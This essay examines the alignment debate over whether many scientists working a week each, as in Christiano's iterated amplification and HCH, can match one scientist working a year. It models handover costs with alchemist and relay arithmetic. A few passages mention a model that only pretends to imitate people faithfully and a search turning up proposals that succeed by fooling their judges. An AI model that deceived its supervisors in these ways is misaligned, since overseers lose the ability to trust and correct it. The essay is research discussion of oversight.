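# Whether many scientists working a week each can replace one scientist working a year

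## The claim and where it came from

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Supervision is part of the difficulty, because people can correct a system only on work they can judge, and researchers expect AI systems to take on work that no single person can judge. One family of proposals would build a stronger supervisor by combining many short stretches of ordinary human thought, each carried out by a person or a model that imitates one. These proposals assume that, in intellectual work generally, many competent people who each work for a short time can do what one competent person does in a long time.

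Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, put the assumption as a question in 2018. The occasion was Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which explained why Yudkowsky thought Christiano's ideas would fail and included Christiano's replies. In the comments, a reader considered problems that seem to take a year of reasoning at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, such as working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it ten thousand times faster. The reader doubted that anyone could safely split such a problem into parts that people can solve without knowing the whole. However it was split, the reader argued, something in the system would have to do the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, gathering new knowledge and drawing new inferences from it.

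Christiano replied by asking whether the reader really meant that 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist thinking for a year. He could not see how that could be true for brain uploading. He could imagine it being true for certain problems that require unusual creativity or complex concepts that a person has to handle intuitively, or where each person receives fewer than 100 bits of input, about a dozen letters of text.

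The reader answered that they would be surprised if the 100,000 failed, so they did not hold the position Christiano was probing. They thought it plausible that large teams of scientists working a week each could reproduce any intellectual progress that humans make. Their doubt was about much shorter periods, such as thirty minutes. Another commenter in the thread doubted that even a week was enough, because a newcomer might spend all of it catching up, so the question stayed open for both lengths of time.

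### The plan behind the question

Christiano's training plan is called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes it for tasks too complicated for a human to evaluate directly. The method builds up a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones, without an external score. The experiments used algorithmic environments, so they show that the training loop can work but not whether people can split up a year of science.

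The loop runs as follows. A person receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions, hands these to several copies of a weak model, and combines the answers. The person with helpers can answer more than the person alone; this is the amplification step. Engineers then train a new model to produce, directly and quickly, the answer that the assisted person produced. This is distillation. The new model replaces the old helpers, the person answers harder questions with its aid, and the cycle starts again. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the framework, puts the cycle in one line, where H is the person and A[n] the model after n rounds:

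A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the simplest variant, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the new model learns to imitate the assisted person.

Suppose the starting model imitates one unaided person, each person consults ten helpers, and every imitation is perfect. After one round the model stands in for eleven people, the one who asked and the ten who answered. After five rounds it stands in for 111,111 people, slightly more than the number in Christiano's question. These people form a tree, in which a worker splits a question into parts, gives them to others and combines their answers. Nobody ever has to assemble them, because in each round the engineers only need to observe one person at a time, working with ten calls to a model.

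If the rounds went on without end and every imitation stayed perfect, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH. *Humans Consulting HCH*, a note he first posted in 2016, describes a person with access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as that person would if they had access to the same machine. So the person consults a copy, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Yudkowsky suggested making the name a recursive acronym. Christiano described HCH as his best precisely specified model of "a human's enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one. In an earlier definition, he gave the person a few days for each question and the normal tools of reasoning, programming, experiment and conversation.

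### Why the lives are short

A model that learns by imitation needs examples, and in this plan each example is a complete piece of work: the question, what the person did with it, and the answer. The longer each person works, the longer an example takes to produce. According to Yudkowsky, this is why Christiano's simulated people live for only a day. If each had to run for a month, the trainers could not collect enough labelled examples.

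Neither man estimated how much labour the scheme would take. Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky considers a million samples of a person thinking for a day, while discussing how to catch a model that only pretends to imitate people faithfully. At 250 working days a year, a million samples would take 4,000 years of labour if each lasted a day, 20,000 if each lasted a week, and more than 83,000 if each lasted a month. Yudkowsky recalls that Christiano once accepted that the scheme might be a gigantic government project able to take millions of samples. Such a project could conceivably pay for a million day-long samples, but a million month-long samples would occupy a workforce the size of a city for a year.

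The time limit also limits what the model can learn. A skill that shows only over several months never appears in a record of one day, and in the version of the plan that Yudkowsky had heard, only abilities a person can show within a day could be amplified. Any ability that takes longer to show has to come from how the one-day pieces of work are combined. Christiano's question about weeks is therefore an easier test for his side than the plan under discussion, which used days. Even if many scientists working a week each could replace one working a year, that would not show that scientists working a day each could.

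### What 100,000 weeks amount to

In Christiano's question, the team has 100,000 working weeks. At 50 weeks a year, that is 2,000 times the labour of the scientist the team has to match. The labour ratio is the total working time that a team of short-lived scientists needs, divided by the time that one continuous worker needs for a result of equal quality. Christiano asked whether a year of science, split into one-week lifetimes, has a labour ratio of 2,000 or less.

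Christiano's phrase "one after another" describes a relay in which each worker inherits the notes and products of those before. With no gaps between workers, 100,000 weeks would take about 1,900 years. Nobody could run such a relay, and Christiano did not propose to, so the question is what is possible in principle, regardless of time and money.

To equal 2,000 hours of continuous work, 100,000 people must each add only 72 seconds' worth on average. Each could spend 39 hours and 58 minutes of the week reading old notes and make a little over a minute's progress, and together they would still match the one scientist's year. Ordinary inefficiency, even if severe, therefore cannot refute the claim. The claim fails only if the time a newcomer needs to understand earlier work well enough to extend it grows to fill the whole week, or if handovers lose as much as each week adds. After that, adding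 more scientists would not advance the project.

The reader who accepted weeks but doubted minutes gave a counterexample with even more scientists, a trillion of them working ten minutes each. That team would have about 83 million working years in total, some 40,000 times the labour of Christiano's. The reader still trusted it less, because they thought the time each scientist had mattered far more than the number of scientists.

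### State

In a relay, each scientist has to pass on the state of the project, which is everything they know or have in mind that affects what they would do next. This includes written records, but also memories of what failed, suspicions about where the trouble lies, and a sense of which parts can still change.

Some work is hard to hand over because it has wide state, meaning state with many parts that affect one another, so a short summary leaves out information needed for the next step. Suppose a helper has spent three weeks on a wedding seating plan for 120 guests. The sheet of paper shows where everybody sits, but not that the uncle is at table four because he is hard of hearing and the band is near table nine, that two cousins are not on speaking terms, or that swapping tables six and seven looks like an improvement but would undo four other arrangements. A successor who has only the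 sheet will make that swap. Addressing the envelopes in alphabetical order is easier to hand over, because the helper only has to say that she has got as far as M.

A long summary may still be enough. The second helper could write down the reason for every seat, and a patient successor could read it all before moving anyone. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether difficult research resembles the seating plan and, if it does, whether the reasons fit into notes that a newcomer can absorb within a week.

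### Several claims in one sentence

People who argue about the 100,000 scientists are often arguing about different claims, and some of these are much easier to defend than others.

Christiano's claim is about the results a team can produce, not how it reaches them. The reader had first described decomposing the task of emulating a year of von Neumann-level reasoning, and Christiano objected that one decomposes the problem, not the person solving it. A team may solve the problem in a way that no single scientist would. For instance, where one scientist has a flash of insight, the team might generate an enormous number of candidate ideas and check each of them. Evidence that a group cannot reproduce an individual's train of thought therefore counts against a stronger claim than the one he made.

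He was content with a labour ratio of 2,000, although he writes in his replies to Yudkowsky's post that even a tenfold slowdown would almost totally doom an approach to alignment, since a less careful developer would win the race. He says further down the thread that the hypothetical amplification process is not intended to be competitive. These positions are compatible because of distillation. The enormous team serves only to define the answer that the model should learn to give, and training replaces most of the team with quick calls to a neural network. The team can therefore be slow as long as the model that learns from it is fast. For a laboratory director thinking of staffing a project with weekly visitors, however, a ratio of 2,000 would rule out the idea.

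How the workers are arranged also matters. The question as he worded it describes a relay, while iterated amplification and HCH are trees. Each newcomer to a relay must absorb the state of the work or depend on notes about it. In a tree nobody needs to hold all of it, and Christiano's answer to the worry about wide state was to distribute the state across a large number of agents. That helps only if people on one branch don't need what those on another are finding out, or can work it out again themselves. Trees are also faster: with ten helpers per person, 111,111 people fit into six levels, and if everyone on a level works at once, the job takes weeks rather than nineteen centuries. A relay is a special case of a tree, because a worker in a tree can write out everything done so far and ask a helper to continue. An objection that applies only to relays therefore does not refute HCH.

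If every scientist in a relay understands the work so far, the last one can explain and defend the result. Workers with shorter lives may become what the reader called human transistors, people who follow local rules and contribute to a computation that none of them understands. Their output could be equally good, but a plan meant to provide trustworthy supervision would still fail, because the workers' good intentions cannot guide a process that none of them can follow. This is Yudkowsky's main complaint about agents that live for a day.

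### Where the comparison with long thinking came from

By 2021 some alignment researchers were using "a human thinking for a long time" as shorthand for what HCH would deliver. A commenter on an online forum questioned this in a discussion about a business owner who, without legal training, could not write a good contract or tell whether a model had written one. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had suggested that the owner would do as well as an expert after studying the relevant law for a year, and that iterated amplification offered a hope of getting this benefit without the year. The commenter pointed out that the method adds people without giving any of them more time, and asked where the idea that the two are equivalent had come from.

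One reply gave the example of a house buyer choosing among hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features worth checking. Given long enough, the buyer could visit them all. With enough clones, the buyer could instead send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have others combine the reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood, and have others compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. The commenter concluded that the idea assumes problems can be factored into smaller ones, and the person who gave the example agreed that, within the larger alignment scheme, it does. House-hunting is also easy to divide, since the clone who measures the walk to the shops needs nothing from the clone who looks up the crime figures. Another participant traced the idea to Christiano's own description of HCH as enlightened judgment. In a further reply,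 a participant conceded that the comparison holds if all goes well, and that nobody knows whether it will.

Shah said that he did not really know where he had picked up the idea, but guessed that it came from long comment threads between Christiano and others. He added that it need not be literally true, because the argument for safety requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert could together be as capable as an expert. The picture of one agent thinking for a long time was mostly an intuition pump, which makes the conclusion feel plausible without proving it. The commenter found this version more sensible, because talk of long thinking wrongly suggests that HCH is structured like a single mind, and Shah agreed.

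Shah's version drops any need to mimic a long train of thought, but its team has to match expertise that it doesn't start with. Christiano's 2018 question was about 100,000 scientists, and the reader who answered him assumed that they all began with the same knowledge. Shah was willing to imagine 2^100 copies of the business owner (about 10^30), so labour is no constraint. But each copy starts out knowing no contract law, and a copy that lives for a week has to learn whatever law its part of the contract requires in that time.

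## The case that week-long scientists are enough

Scientists who arrive already trained can spend their week on the problem instead of on the basics of the field. In the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano argued to the reader who had brought up brain uploading that a hard scientific problem has many pieces that suit such people. Solving the problem means considering several possible approaches. Judging an approach means checking its constraints and its separate steps, and building models of whatever it depends on. Building a model means choosing between rival hypotheses by comparing each one with many observations. Christiano was confident that people can divide this work, though not with full efficiency, and the reader agreed with all of this.

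A scientist who works alone for a year goes through the same lists. She checks one constraint in February and another in June, and by November she no longer remembers the February measurements in detail. She works from her notes, much as a successor would. The successor lacks only what she has learned but not written down, and Christiano's case holds only if that is small or replaceable.

### Brain uploading, one week at a time

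Christiano did not take the uploading example any further than these general layers. One path from the top question to a week's work might run as follows, with details that are only an illustration:

| Layer | Question |
|---|---|
| Problem | How can someone copy a human mind into a computer and run it 10,000 times faster? |
| Approach | Would it work to preserve a brain, image it in thin slices and simulate the wiring? |
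| Constraint | Do the images contain enough to work out how strongly each nerve cell acts on its neighbours? |
| Model | How does the strength of a connection depend on its visible shape? |
| Hypothesis | Is the strength proportional to the area where the two cells touch? |
| Observations | In these twelve sets of measurements, how far off is that rule? |

The scientist who gets the last question doesn't need an opinion about uploading. She receives twelve data sets in which experimenters measured the strength of connections and then imaged them, a definition of contact area, and a page on why the answer matters. She fits the rule, records the typical error for each data set, and describes any connections where the rule fails badly. Someone who knows statistics and a little neuroscience could do this in a week and leave a report that a stranger can use.

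Suppose a question is split into three approaches, with six constraints on each approach, three models for each constraint, four hypotheses for each model and 20 batches of data for each hypothesis. The bottom layer then has 3 × 6 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 4,320 assignments. The layers above it contain 292 questions, each of which has to be split up and later have its answers combined. With real people on one-week contracts, whoever splits a question will have left before the answers come back, so a second person has to combine them. The total is 4,320 + 2 × 292 = 4,904 working weeks. If everyone in a layer works at the same time, one pass down the tree and back up takes eleven weeks, and 100,000 scientists could make twenty passes, each starting from the report of the one before.

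The lone scientist has time in her year for about one in a hundred of these assignments, so she has to guess well which ones matter. Much of what people mean by scientific judgment is the ability to make that guess. The team can do all the assignments, so where it lacks her judgment, it can often check everything instead. This seems to me the best reason to believe Christiano about uploading.

The answers have to be combined at every layer, and this gets harder towards the top. Comparing rival hypotheses is easy, because the reports give errors for the same connections. One layer up, somebody has to read all the lists of exceptions side by side, since connections that fit none of the rules may share a feature nobody had asked about. An average error of 20 per cent is tolerable only if a simulated circuit with such errors still behaves like a real one, and that result comes from a different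 branch.

Running speed connects branches that look even less related. At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-millisecond delay between two nerve cells shrinks to a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so the computer cannot keep the two cells farther apart than that. If those studying cell models find that each cell needs a hundred times more computing than expected, the hardware designers need to know, because the larger machine may no longer fit within the limit. A coordinator who sees both reports can send a new question down the tree on the next pass. The scheme fails if the coordinator doesn't recognise that the two findings affect each other.

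### House-hunting as the easy case

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI risk, gave the example of a house buyer whose clones each check one feature of one neighbourhood. With 300 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features to check, the buyer needs 270,000 clones, plus another 9,000 to combine the reports into a verdict on each neighbourhood. Finding the best of the 9,000 neighbourhoods by knockout tournament then takes 8,999 comparisons over 14 rounds.

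The buyer can list the features in advance, although somebody who visits twenty cities in person may discover along the way that they care about noise. The features interact only a little. For example, the walk to the shops matters less to a buyer who is willing to own a car. The tournament also needs consistent preferences. If the clones prefer the first neighbourhood to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, the winner depends on the draw. In uploading, scientists have to discover much of the list as they go, and the interactions between items can decide whether the project is possible at all.

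Cotra was defending the division of only some intellectual work. In the alignment scheme she had in mind, the team has to split one question into manageable parts: how good an AI's proposed action would be. If the AI proposes a complete design for uploading, the parts are already specified, and the team can start checking them. That brings the task closer to house-hunting, though the parts of a bad design can each pass inspection and still not work together.

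### Ideas that nobody assigned

A tree of assignments covers only the branches somebody thought of. To find other ideas, Christiano proposed searching through a great many human suggestions instead of relying on a flash of insight. Another commenter objected that the searchers would need some way to order the possibilities so that they didn't all look in the same place. Christiano answered that they could pick at random.

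If each scientist has one chance in 10,000 of finding the key idea during their week, the probability that all 100,000 miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Having many scientists therefore makes up for each one's small chance, but it doesn't help with an idea that comes only to people who have worked on the problem for months, because then each scientist's chance is zero.

Somebody also has to recognise the right idea among tens of thousands of others. Christiano agreed that his proposal only turns the problem of finding a good solution into the problem of judging solutions securely. A search that powerful may turn up a proposal that succeeds mainly by fooling the judges. He hoped that the team of judges could be much larger than the team of searchers, and that judging could also be split into parts.

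### Spreading a theory over several people

The reader who trusted week-long scientists guessed that a newcomer could learn the distilled results of all earlier work in a day or two. If this takes two days of a five-day week, 84 newcomers have about as many productive days as one scientist has in 50 weeks, and the labour ratio is below two. Everyone on such a project understands it, so that understanding doesn't have to be divided among them.

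For a project too large to learn in two days, Christiano would divide the knowledge as well as the work. His example is the theory that reality is the only object satisfying two constraints, A and B. One person is responsible for representing A and another for representing B, so together they hold the whole theory even though neither of them knows it.

A number puzzle illustrates how they could use it. The secret number is below 77. Ann knows that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and Ben knows that it leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. If a colleague proposes 16, Ann can reject it without knowing Ben's rule. If the colleague asks whether the number is even, neither can answer alone, because each rule allows both odd and even numbers. But Ben can send Ann the seven numbers that fit his rule (5, 16, 27, 38, 49, 60 and 71). Only 38 also fits Ann's rule, so she can tell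 the colleague that the number is even.

In the uploading project, one group might know what the images imply about the strength of connections, and another what electrical recordings imply about the behaviour of circuits. The correct model of the cell must satisfy both constraints. The groups can test any proposed model, but finding one that satisfies both is harder, since each constraint may allow millions of candidates instead of seven. A person who held both constraints in mind might notice a short cut that neither group can see.

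Christiano asked his critics to name something a person can do with knowledge in their head that a group cannot do with the same knowledge spread among its members. He believed that people can distribute anything they can formalise. The challenge is fair, but a critic's failure to meet it would be weak evidence for his view, because the skills most likely to be hard to distribute are also the hardest to describe.

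### Why the waste might not matter

All this takes a huge amount of labour, but with distillation nobody has to do most of it. When a commenter in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* complained that brute-force search would be too slow to compete, Christiano replied that waste in the hypothetical team mainly affects how many rounds of training the engineers need. He thought the pace of training would depend mostly on how fast the network can learn new things. He was even willing to have one branch redo all of another branch's work instead of communicating with it, although the amount of repeated work can grow very quickly.

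With ten helpers per person, each round makes the team the model represents about ten times larger. A team that wastes nine-tenths of its effort therefore needs one extra round to make up for it. A labour ratio of 2,000, the most Christiano's question allows, would need four. If each round works, he is right that waste hardly matters.

Each round has to produce a good enough imitation, though. Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, and that it would be harder, for example, to build a Go program that a scholar would mistake for the master Shusaku than one that beats him. Christiano agreed completely and said that his approach does not rely on perfect imitation. He expected the imitations to make many mistakes and perhaps not to be competent, which amplification would have to make up for. If each round of imitation preserved 95 per cent of the correct answers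 and nothing repaired the damage, four extra rounds would lose almost a fifth of them. Asking several copies the same question and comparing their answers would help only with mistakes that the copies do not share.

Even if the imitation were perfect, the team might never reach the result. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead for good moves, a network learns to predict what the search will find, and the next search starts from the improved network. Yudkowsky pointed out that Go has an outside score, because every game ends in a win or a loss. He imagined a different Go network that finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Engineers could train a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, let the first continue from there, and repeat. Once the first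 network has reached its limit, the second only helps it get to the same move sooner, and without an outside score the engineers couldn't tell from the procedure that play had stopped improving.

A team of scientists that settles on a wrong theory, or keeps returning to the same ideas, would likewise yield a model that quickly gives the wrong theory. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected people, even with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers. But that expectation is the claim in dispute, and his argument about cost assumes it rather than supporting it.

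When labour is plentiful, much of it can go into checking. In a later discussion, a defender of HCH suggested that the person at the top should pass a hard question unchanged to a community of teams, who would try different approaches and criticise one another, and that more than 99 per cent of the effort could go into making the answer robust. A critic replied that somebody who can't tell real expertise from prestigious fakery can't tell who is good at spotting fakery either, so delegating the judgment doesn't help. This problem is greater for Shah's business owner, who knows no law, than for scientists judging work in their own field.

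### What the defenders said later

Christiano expected experiments to settle the matter. In 2018 he saw a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break up tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, without each person just following mechanical rules like a transistor in a computer. He hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years, though for hard tasks these would be partial. Either machine learning would automate some of the work, or people would fill in parts of the reasoning only when somebody challenged them.

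Two years later a commenter asked whether the demonstrations had appeared. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier than the optimisation example but subject to basically the same difficulties. He said progress had been much slower than he had hoped, and invited the commenter to ask again in a year and count a lack of improvement as further evidence. By 2022, according to a critic who had discussed the plan with him, he had moved on to more foundational research. That doesn't mean he had retracted his case, but the demonstrations would have been the best support for it.

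In his 2018 summary of the debate, Shah reported a weak intuition that many important tasks cannot easily be decomposed, but he was optimistic that experiments would find out. In 2022, when a critic compared HCH to a dysfunctional bureaucracy, Shah replied that a team of copies should do better because it can work out an elaborate procedure for cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a human organisation has to teach it to every employee. Giving 100,000 scientists a four-week course would take 8,000 working years, but a model has to learn the material only once. The critic accepted this point and wanted somebody to test it on people. Shah also said that he had expected little from Ought's experiments, in which each person had only minutes, and that half an hour each would have made him significantly more optimistic.

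Cotra hoped that HCH would replicate the benefits of long thinking, but did not treat supervision of this kind as the only way forward. Yudkowsky and Cotra discussed a system that would be better than people at engineering but worse at modelling and manipulating people. Cotra wrote that if developers could build such a system and use it to reduce the danger from other AI projects, they might not need to work out how to supervise arbitrary superhuman models.

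AI companies have since improved their models' reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a more recent forum discussion, one participant asked whether this meant that iterated amplification could not make today's language models arbitrarily capable. Another replied that much of the new training also involves working something out slowly, then learning to do it faster. That resembles distillation, but the checkable answers provide the outside score that Yudkowsky's imaginary Go network lacked. The success of this training is therefore only weak evidence that a team of short-lived scientists would converge on the truth without such a score.

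## The case that a newcomer cannot take in the state of the work

A scientist who joins a project for a week has to read before she can contribute, and the reading comes out of the same 40 hours as the work. A commenter in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* doubted that even a week was enough, and believed that the most important creative problems in science and engineering tend to have wide state that people cannot easily compress. Each scientist could then spend the whole week digesting what others had done and leave before adding anything, so the project could run for 1,900 years and make no progress after the first.

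The commenter claimed only that they could easily imagine this. They reasoned by comparing two ways of searching for a good solution. A stranger can take over the first at any point but probably cannot take over the second.

### Work that fits in a table

The simplex algorithm is a standard method for finding the most profitable plan when profit and the materials used are proportional to the quantities made. Suppose a workshop earns 30 euros on each table and 20 on each chair. It has wood for four pieces of furniture in all and varnish for three tables, and chairs need no varnish. The method starts from the plan of making nothing. At each step a worker picks a change that would raise the profit and continues it until some material runs out. The first worker adds tables until the varnish runs out at three, for a profit of 90 euros. The second sees that there is wood for one more piece and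 adds a chair, which raises the profit to 110 euros. The third finds that every change would lower the profit, and stops.

Each worker hands on only a grid of 15 numbers, the tableau, which shows the current plan, what remains of each material and what each change would earn. The next worker doesn't need to know which plans the earlier workers went through. A larger problem has a larger grid, but the grid doesn't grow as the work proceeds, so the thousandth worker has no more to read than the second. The commenter expected such cases to raise little concern about safety anyway, because people understand how the whole procedure fits together.

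### Work in which every branch informs the others

Other searches have more to keep track of. The commenter mentioned the search's current position, the places it has been, and earlier judgments about where to go next. Their example was a program that plays a game by looking ahead through a tree of moves and replies. A different short-lived worker could take each branch, decide which moves to pass down for further study, and report a verdict upwards. This works well if the branches are independent. AlphaGo nearly fits the description, because the network it uses for intuition changes only between games, and every worker could carry a copy.

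The commenter then imagined a better program that refines its intuition during the game. If exploring one branch showed that a group of stones in the corner was weaker than it looked, the program should slightly adjust its estimates on every other branch. Similarly, a scientist on the brain-uploading project might discover in March that one laboratory's recordings drift as the room warms up. From then on she would read every result from that laboratory differently, and she would trust certain theories less without being able to list them all.

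Redoing other branches' work, as Christiano was willing to do, soon takes up too many weeks here. If each branch draws on all the earlier ones and redoes every one of them separately, the second branch takes two weeks, the third four and the fourth eight. Sixteen branches use 65,535 of the 100,000 weeks, and a seventeenth would need another 65,536. Distillation could avoid most of this repetition, but the worker who receives the lessons of sixteen branches still has to absorb them within her week, and redoing the work doesn't reduce the time she needs for that.

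### The alchemists

The reader who trusted week-long scientists thought a similar limit would apply to shorter lives, and illustrated it with *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), a short story by Scott Alexander. A king's son is dying, and an envoy asks the guild of alchemists why its best members won't leave their studies for a few weeks to save him. The alchemist who receives him asks in return why it takes years to become an architect when anyone can read the books much faster. The envoy, a soldier who knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, admits that he is not Caesar's equal.

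The alchemist then describes a science that students learn in a tenth of the time it took to discover. Nobody can advance it without knowing all of it, and two people cannot divide it between them. The first master works for 70 years and writes a book. His successor reads for 7 years and does research for 63, bringing the total to 133 years' worth of knowledge. The next reads for 13.3 years and does research for 56.7, bringing it to about 190. (Alexander gives this student 66.7 years of research and a total of 200, but that would take a life of 80 years. His later figures are correct.) After about forty lifetimes, a student reads for 69 years and has one year left for research. The fiftieth alchemist does five months of original research and the hundredth about a day. The total approaches 700 years but never reaches it.

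The guild's remedy is to employ editors, who study a master's book only to rewrite it. If their textbook teaches the subject in a twentieth of the time it took to discover, the ceiling doubles to 1,400 years. But an editor can rewrite only what he understands, so he must first learn the subject as the students do. The guild therefore trains teachers, and teachers of teachers, until the textbooks are so good that a teacher can improve one only in the last days of his life. Because of this work, the guild cannot spare anyone for the prince.

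The envoy objects that architecture doesn't work this way, and the alchemist agrees. An architect can make discoveries before he has mastered the whole field, and one can work on walls while another works on windows. A commenter on the story was thankful that most important fields are easier to divide up than alchemy, then wondered whether that was selection bias. It could be, since a field that nobody could divide up would have stalled early and would look unimportant today.

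Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs change as people pass them on, have derived the same kind of ceiling. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, simulated people who have a fixed amount of effort to give and must learn earlier discoveries before they can add new ones. Knowledge levels off when learning takes more effort as more becomes known. André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, explain their version with a Dino Buzzati story in which builders keep adding to the Eiffel Tower until climbing up every morning and down every evening leaves no time for building.

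In these models, a ceiling follows from certain assumptions about how long learning takes. Its height depends on how much faster people learn things than discover them. Alexander's ratio of one to ten is not a measurement, and neither is the similar ratio of one to eight in an example by André and Baumard, who chose it to make a graph readable.

### What fits into forty hours

The alchemists' arithmetic carries over to week-long scientists if a lifetime T is 40 working hours. Let d be the hours a newcomer needs to absorb one hour of retained past work. When N hours of work have accumulated, the next scientist reads for dN hours and adds T − dN. Starting from nothing, n scientists accumulate

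N = (T/d)(1 − (1 − d)^n)

hours of progress, counted in the time that one continuous worker would need for it. As n grows, N approaches T/d, where reading fills the whole week. The values of d below are illustrations.

| d | Time to absorb a colleague's 40 hours | Ceiling | Scientists needed for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 hours | 400 hours | No number is enough |
| 0.02 | 48 minutes | 2,000 hours | No number is quite enough |
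| 0.019 | 46 minutes | 2,105 hours | About 156 |
| 0.01 | 24 minutes | 4,000 hours | About 69 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 minutes | 40,000 hours | About 51 |

At Alexander's rate of a tenth, the relay stalls at 400 hours of progress, which one scientist working continuously would make in ten weeks. The first 44 scientists produce 396 of those hours, and the remaining 99,956 together add the other four. For the relay to match a 2,000-hour year, the rate, d, must be below 0.02. If d is 0.01, about 69 scientists do as much as one scientist working continuously for 50 weeks, and most laboratories would consider that loss tolerable.

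Christiano's very large team makes almost no difference here. When d is 0.019, the labour ratio is only about three. At 0.0199, about 264 scientists are enough, and at 0.02 the relay fails however many people join it. There is hardly any value of d for which a relay needs thousands of people and still succeeds, so assuming a large team cannot make up for not knowing d.

Nobody in the thread measured d, the hours of catching up needed per hour of earlier work. The reader who guessed that catching up would take a day or two was thinking of decades or centuries of reasoning. If newcomers learn twenty years' worth in two eight-hour days, d is 0.0004, fifty times lower than it needs to be. At that rate, week-long scientists could carry a project to 50 years of work, but scientists who live for half an hour would stall at 1,250 hours, or about seven and a half months, which fits the reader's doubts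 about shorter lives. Many of them might not even get that far, because some of the catch-up time is the same at any stage of a project. If every newcomer needs s hours to understand the question and find the tools, the ceiling falls from T/d to (T − s)/d, where T is a scientist's working life in hours. An s of half an hour hardly affects the week-long scientists but leaves the half-hour scientists no time to work.

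School mathematics suggests how small d can become. Mesoudi notes that British pupils learn the subject roughly in the order in which people discovered it. They learn arithmetic (known to the Babylonians by about 2000 BC) at five to seven, calculus (from the 1680s) at 16 to 18, and measure theory (from around 1900) at 22 or later. Less than two decades of education thus cover the main results of nearly 4,000 years. But teachers have had a long time to improve the explanations, and even master's students learn nothing discovered after about 1900. A scientist who joins a project for a week already has this kind of education. She still has to absorb the project's own work, some of which a colleague may have written up in a hurry only days earlier.

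### More scientists at once

Suppose that ten scientists in the relay work side by side each week, and that each reads everything the previous groups produced. If d is 0.1, the first group produces 400 hours of work, and the second group spends its whole week reading it. With twenty in each group, the first produces 800 hours of work, and each scientist in the second can read at most half of it. Progress stops once the reading takes each scientist 40 hours, whatever the size of the group.

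André and Baumard draw the same conclusion about whole societies: adding people who cannot get beyond existing knowledge does not produce more of it. Mesoudi allows numbers a small effect in one of his models, where everyone copies the most skilled member of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people happen to surpass it, and a larger population has a better best copy. If the losses in copying grow in proportion to skill, average skill changes in each generation by

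b(0.577 + ln P) − aZ

where P is the population, Z the skill already accumulated, b the spread in how well people copy, and a the loss per unit of skill. Skill therefore stops rising at Z = b(0.577 + ln P)/a. To raise this ceiling fivefold, as a relay stuck at 400 hours would have to, the population must grow from ten to about a million.

Replacing people one at a time, so that newcomers can learn from colleagues who are still there, does not by itself remove the limit. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* simulates agents who die at different times and copy their most successful neighbours. Each agent still has a finite budget and uses part of it for every level it copies. Overlap would help real scientists only if a colleague can explain the work faster than a newcomer could read it, which would lower d.

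### Shorter notes

A successor doesn't have to repeat the work to understand it. If three weeks of experiments failed because a dye faded, she may need only one line in the notes. Better summaries lower d, the fraction of the original working time that a newcomer needs to catch up, and halving d doubles the ceiling on how much work can accumulate. But if d is a tenth, the ceiling is ten weeks, and notes would have to become about five times quicker to absorb to raise it to a year.

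Shorter notes can also lose information. Suppose each handover loses a share r of the accumulated work, because nobody wrote it down or the summary left it out. The ceiling is then approximately T/(d + r). With complete notes and a d of 0.01, the ceiling is 4,000 hours. With a summary that takes half as long to read but loses 2 per cent at each handover, it is only about 1,600. A successor who inherits the wedding seating plan without the reasons for it has very little to read, but r is very high. When state is wide, note-writers may be unable to lower either d or r without raising the other.

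Tools can help newcomers more than summaries can. André and Baumard point out that Buzzati's builders could have gone on if they had also built a lift. For scientists, a lift might be a program that runs all the earlier analyses, so that a newcomer can use them without studying how they work, though also without being able to tell when they go wrong. A tool raises the limit on how far the team can get only if it shortens the reading, since one that only speeds up new work brings the team to the same limit sooner.

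The result depends heavily on whether reading time is cut once or keeps falling relative to the work. Suppose the first scientist's week of work takes four hours to absorb, as at Alexander's rate, but reading time then grows only with the square root of the accumulated work. The ceiling rises from 400 hours to 4,000, and a little over 100 scientists can match one scientist's year. If reading time stops growing, as with the simplex tableau, there is no ceiling.

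### Specialists

If each scientist needs only a fraction f of what the others have done, the ceiling rises to T/(fd). With d still at a tenth, the ceiling is 4,000 hours for scientists who need a tenth of the state, and about 69 of them match the year. For those who need a fifth, the ceiling is 2,000 hours, which they can approach but not reach. In the model, Christiano's reply that a large team can share the state amounts to a smaller f. Wide state is the case where f stays close to one, because a newcomer cannot safely ignore most of what the others know.

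Even when f is small, somebody has to know which part of the project a newcomer needs to know. In *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis*, the alchemist offers to let the envoy carry the architecture book while he builds. The envoy answers that he wouldn't know what to consider when building a wall, so he would have to search the whole book every time. An experienced colleague could pick out the right part of the project for a newcomer, but she would need to know much more than a tenth of it to do so.

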